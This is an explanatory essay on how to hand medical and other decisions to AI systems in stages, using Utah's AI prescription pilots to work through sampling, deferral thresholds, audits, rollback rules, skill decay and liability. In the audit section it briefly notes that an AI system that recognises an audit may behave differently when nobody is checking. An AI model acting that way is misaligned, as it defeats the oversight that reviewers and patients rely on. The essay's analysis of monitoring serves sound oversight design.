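Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the doctors notice every error. If 100 prescriptions contain no errors, then by the rule of three we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. If there are still no errors by the end of stage 2, the limit would be 0.6 per cent if the stage ends at 500 patients in total, or 0.5 per cent if it covers 500 further patients.

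Stage 3 produces evidence much more slowly. If stage 2 took eight weeks to go from the 100th patient to the 500th, the system would be treating 50 patients a week, and a 10 per cent sample would include five of them each week. The remaining 40 weeks of the pilot would add 200 reviewed cases. On their own, 200 clean cases only show that the error rate is below 1.5 per cent, so the state would know less about the system's performance in stage 3 than about its performance in stage 2.

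The pilot allows up to five disagreements with doctors in 100 cases, though, and luck can decide whether a system stays within that limit. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 92 per cent would have about an 18 per cent chance of passing. One with a rate of 96 per cent, roughly the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, would have about a 21 per cent chance of failing. With 500 cases and the same 95 per cent threshold, the weaker system would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing.

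The American College of Physicians objected to a similar Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, because agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. The objection is correct for at least two reasons. Doctors may approve a wrong answer because they have already seen it, and a disagreement over two similar creams lowers the agreement rate as much as a failure to notice a pregnancy.

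Utah has partial answers to both problems. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI system and how often doctors disagree with each other. If two doctors choose different creams for 6 per cent of patients, it is nothing to worry about when a doctor and the AI system disagree for 5 per cent. Doctronic also rates each disagreement by the risk to the patient. It rated none above "minor-to-moderate" in about the first three months, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

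Rare cases need a separate test. If 2 of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the system stops both times, it could still miss most pregnancies, because two correct stops are consistent with an error rate of up to 78 per cent. Testers can instead submit 300 invented applications from pregnant patients in an afternoon. This works well for hard stops because the testers already know that the system should stop.

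The Doctronic pilot had a related problem, because it could originally leave its first stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind. The state later changed this to 250 for each group of medicines. If there were ten groups with equal numbers of prescriptions, the old rule would have let a group advance after only 25 cases. Even with no errors in 25 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 11 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent after 250 cases with no errors.

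### How long a sample takes to reveal a problem

Suppose the acne system's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent after it reaches stage 3. Reviewers need to check 59 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. At five cases a week, that takes 12 weeks, during which the system issues 600 prescriptions and gets about 30 wrong.

Even then, one error wouldn't prove that the error rate had risen, because at the old rate of 1 per cent a sample of 60 would contain at least one error 45 per cent of the time. If the reviewers wait for a second error before raising the alarm, they will raise it 81 per cent of the time when the rate has risen to 5 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time when it is still 1 per cent.

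Sampling weekly rather than monthly makes little difference at this volume, because either way the reviewers need 12 weeks to collect enough cases. The interval matters a great deal if the service grows. With 750 patients a week, a weekly sample would contain 75 cases, and the reviewers would probably find the problem in the first sample, after about 38 wrong prescriptions, compared with 150 if they checked only every four weeks.

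A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule for a small service. Reviewing 30 cases a week instead of five would cut the delay from 12 weeks to two and, at five minutes a case, take only about two more hours a week. Once a service sees more than 300 patients a week, a 10 per cent sample is enough to provide those 30 cases.

In addition to the sample, Utah has doctors review every reported side effect. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. These checks should catch some wrong prescriptions sooner than the sample does, but not the ones that patients don't notice.

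Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such pilots make human review occasional instead of continuous. Staged delegation is meant to do this, so the objection alone isn't a reason to reject the design. A better test is how many people would be harmed before anyone noticed a problem. If reviewers check only a small sample each week, that number could be too high for a drug more dangerous than an acne cream.

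### Which cases to sample

Checking a random sample is the simplest way to estimate the error rate, but it finds few errors. Suppose an advisor answers 1,000 questions and a reviewer has time to check 100 of the answers. The advisor is confident about 900 answers, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and unsure about the other 100, of which 20 per cent are wrong.

| Answers checked | Errors found, on average | Errors found if the confident answers become 5% wrong |
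|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| All 100 unsure answers | 20 | 20 |
| 60 unsure and 40 confident answers | 12.4 | 14 |

Checking only the unsure answers finds the most errors, but it would never reveal a decline in the confident answers. Checking a mix of unsure and confident answers finds most of those errors and also gives some warning of such a decline.

A reviewer who uses a mixed sample has to correct for it when estimating the overall error rate. If the reviewer checks 60 of the 100 unsure answers and 40 of the 900 confident ones, each error found counts as about 1.7 errors (100/60) in the first group and 22.5 (900/40) in the second. If the reviewer finds 12 errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 20 + 22.5, or about 43 errors in 1,000 answers. The single error in the second group accounts for more than half of the estimate because the reviewer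 checked so few confident answers.

If two answers are equally likely to be wrong but a mistake in one would do ten times as much harm, checking that one prevents ten times as much harm on average. A sensible plan is to check all the answers where an error would be disastrous, many of those the advisor is unsure about, and a random sample of the rest. The advisor and its maker shouldn't know in advance which answers are in the sample.

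### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An advisor can also hand difficult cases to a person before anyone acts on its answer. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for this in research, published in 1957 and 1970, on machines that read printed characters. If handing over a case costs c and a wrong answer costs L, the machine should hand over any case in which its probability of being wrong is greater than c/L.

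Chow's rule assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If the person is wrong with probability h, passing the case on costs c + hL, so the threshold becomes

c/L + h.

Suppose a doctor takes 10 minutes to review an acne case and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a wrong prescription is as bad as losing 200 minutes of the doctor's time. The system should then refer a case to the doctor when its own chance of error is above 10/200 + 0.02, or 7 per cent, which means whenever it is less than 93 per cent sure.

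The next table applies this to 1,000 cases. The system's confidence is 99 per cent in 700 cases, 95 per cent in 200 and 70 per cent in 100, and it is well calibrated.

| Cases passed to the doctor | Wrong prescriptions | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 9,400 |
| The 100 at 70% | 19 | **4,800** |
| The 300 at 70% or 95% | 13 | 5,600 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 14,000 |

Having the doctor decide every case costs the most and leads to slightly more errors than passing on only the hardest 100. But the doctor may find those cases hard too. If the doctor were wrong about a quarter of them, passing them on would save nothing.

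The rule fails when the stated confidence is wrong. Suppose the system is right in only 80 per cent of the 200 cases for which it reports 95 per cent confidence. It will keep those cases, because 95 per cent is above the threshold, and make 40 errors. The errors will use up 8,000 minutes, whereas passing the cases on would have used 2,800.

If the system's more confident answers are still right more often, the user can go by past results instead of its stated confidence and pass on any group of answers that has been wrong more than 7 per cent of the time. If its stated confidence is 95 per cent for every answer, the user needs some other sign of difficulty. Under Utah's hard stops, for example, a pregnant patient's case goes to a doctor however confident the system is. These stops resemble Lange's conditions for withholding deference, except that the system applies them automatically.

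### Audits as a deterrent

Some advisors make errors on purpose because doing the work properly takes longer. Suppose a landlord pays a contractor to test the smoke alarms in 200 flats, and the contractor saves £15 each time they skip a flat and report that its alarm works. The landlord can't retest every alarm, but can retest some at random and charge a penalty for each false report.

Let g be what the contractor gains from the shortcut, a the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit exposes the shortcut, and F the penalty. A contractor who cares only about money will do the work properly if

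a × d × F > g.

If the landlord audits 5 per cent of flats and an audit exposes a false report 90 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be more than £15 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about £333. If the landlord audits 20 per cent, £84 is enough.

The penalty should also grow with the number of shortcuts. Suppose the only penalty is losing future work worth £2,000. This deters the contractor from skipping one flat, because the expected loss is £90 and the gain is £15. But skipping all 200 would save £3,000, more than the contractor could lose.

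In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the probability of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. But much of the money still went missing, and some project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, a shortcut with a lower d in the formula because auditors were less likely to treat it as an offence.

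The formula fits a contractor better than an AI system, because the contractor can weigh the penalty and has money to lose. Announcing an audit won't make an AI system more careful about a kind of skin it misreads. Training can penalise shortcuts, but a system that recognises an audit may behave differently when nobody is checking. However, an error found in one copy of the software usually exists in all of them, so the developer can correct every copy at once.

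Penalties can still influence the company behind the system. A company that pays for doctors' time has a reason to pass fewer cases to them, so Utah tries to write its agreements so that companies gain nothing by doing this. The state may also cap a company's penalties for breaking the rules, though patients can still sue. A cap reduces F and makes frequent audits more important.

The reviewers have incentives too. Zaid Fadul, one of the doctors overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. There is no sign that this has affected the reviews, but it is a good reason for the state to check the company's figures, as it says it does, and to have outside auditors examine the records.

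### When to take a decision back

After months of smooth delegation, people have reasons to explain away a bad result. They may have reassigned the reviewers or promised savings to someone else. It is therefore best to decide at the start what would end or reduce the delegation. For the acne system, the rules might look like this.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find two errors in 60 sampled cases | Review every case afterwards until somebody finds the cause |
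| A patient suffers serious harm | Return to approving every prescription beforehand |
| The developer releases a new version | Test it on a private set of scored cases, then repeat stage 2 |
| A new kind of patient or medicine appears | Start at stage 1 for those cases only |
| No doctor is available to take over | Stop issuing prescriptions |

Utah has a similar rule for serious harm. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

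Bad luck will sometimes trigger the two-error rule. If the true error rate stays at 1 per cent and the reviewers apply the rule to four separate samples of 60 each year, they have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. That is tolerable because a false alarm leads to only a few weeks of extra reviewing. The reviewers would need stronger evidence to cancel the programme permanently.

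People may also disagree about whether a problem calls for a return to full review or a complete stop. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a reasonable answer if the doctors are really checking, but it would not hold at a later stage, when the AI system was deciding alone.

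### Keeping the skill to check

Taking back a decision works only if someone can still make it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the everyday practice people need to step in when it fails.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The organisation decides how much practice to pay for, knowing that skills fade without it. These results come from a numerical example with two of the checkers the paper considers.

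| | Less informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, practice adds so little on an ordinary day that the organisation stops paying for it. When the checker fails, the staff start relearning at once, and the gap between the two organisations shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods of the model.

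Even if the staff never relearned anything, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19 per cent of the time. But staff would catch only 21.5 per cent of errors during a failure, which matters if missing a single error then could be catastrophic. Keeping them skilled enough to catch half of all errors at any time would raise the example organisation's costs by about 15 per cent. Staff could also flag more doubtful cases during a failure. If they wrongly flagged 20 per cent of correct work instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors.

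Promising to retrain people when the need arises is not enough. If skills fade by 10 per cent per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation has to start with 37 per cent more skill than it needs, because skills will fade three times before the training takes effect (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

The numbers in the model are invented, but there is some evidence that real skills decline. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which they use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers compared the two periods without assigning doctors to AI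 at random, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. In simulator tests, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation had kept much of their ability to handle the controls, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position. Another simulator study, of 126 pilots, found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

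Regulators in some fields therefore require practice. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

A clinic could use its audit as practice for doctors by having them diagnose the sampled cases from the photographs before they see the AI system's answers. Five easy cases a week is not much practice, so the clinic might add some difficult ones from its archive.

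### Who answers for the decision

In the later stages of the Doctronic pilot, the AI system will decide on renewals alone, but Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will still be named as the prescriber. The acne pilot also puts a doctor's name on every prescription. If there were 750 prescriptions a week and doctors reviewed a 10 per cent sample, 675 patients a week would receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who had never looked at their case.

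Courts have been strict with lawyers in a similar position. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted six cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when the other side couldn't find them. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people representing themselves, and not all led to a penalty.

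Lawyers cannot escape responsibility by showing that somebody else used the AI. In a 2025 case before the High Court in London, 18 of the 45 cases cited in support of a claim did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

When a lawyer signs a filing in a US federal court, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) adds that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read all the remaining contracts. Lawyers can therefore delegate some work in stages, but they must still check that each cited case exists, which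 takes about two minutes.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence once the system does the routine work.

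Critics object that the person overseeing a system often can't prevent its mistakes and is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* (2019), because they protect the technology and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He would require agencies to show, before using a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

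This objection is a weak defense of the lawyers, who could have found the invented cases in minutes. It is a much stronger defense of a doctor blamed for one of 675 prescriptions that, under the pilot's design, they were not supposed to review. It is fair to hold the doctor responsible for the treatment rules they approved and the sample they checked. The company should bear most of the responsibility for the other errors, because it chose how many cases to review and keeps the savings.

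Utah's agreement with Nolla largely does this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the two Nolla companies fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and bars their terms of service from excluding liability for harm caused by its output. The state also requires companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to set aside their own money. A patient who has a bad reaction can therefore seek compensation from the company without proving that the doctor named on the prescription should have noticed the mistake.
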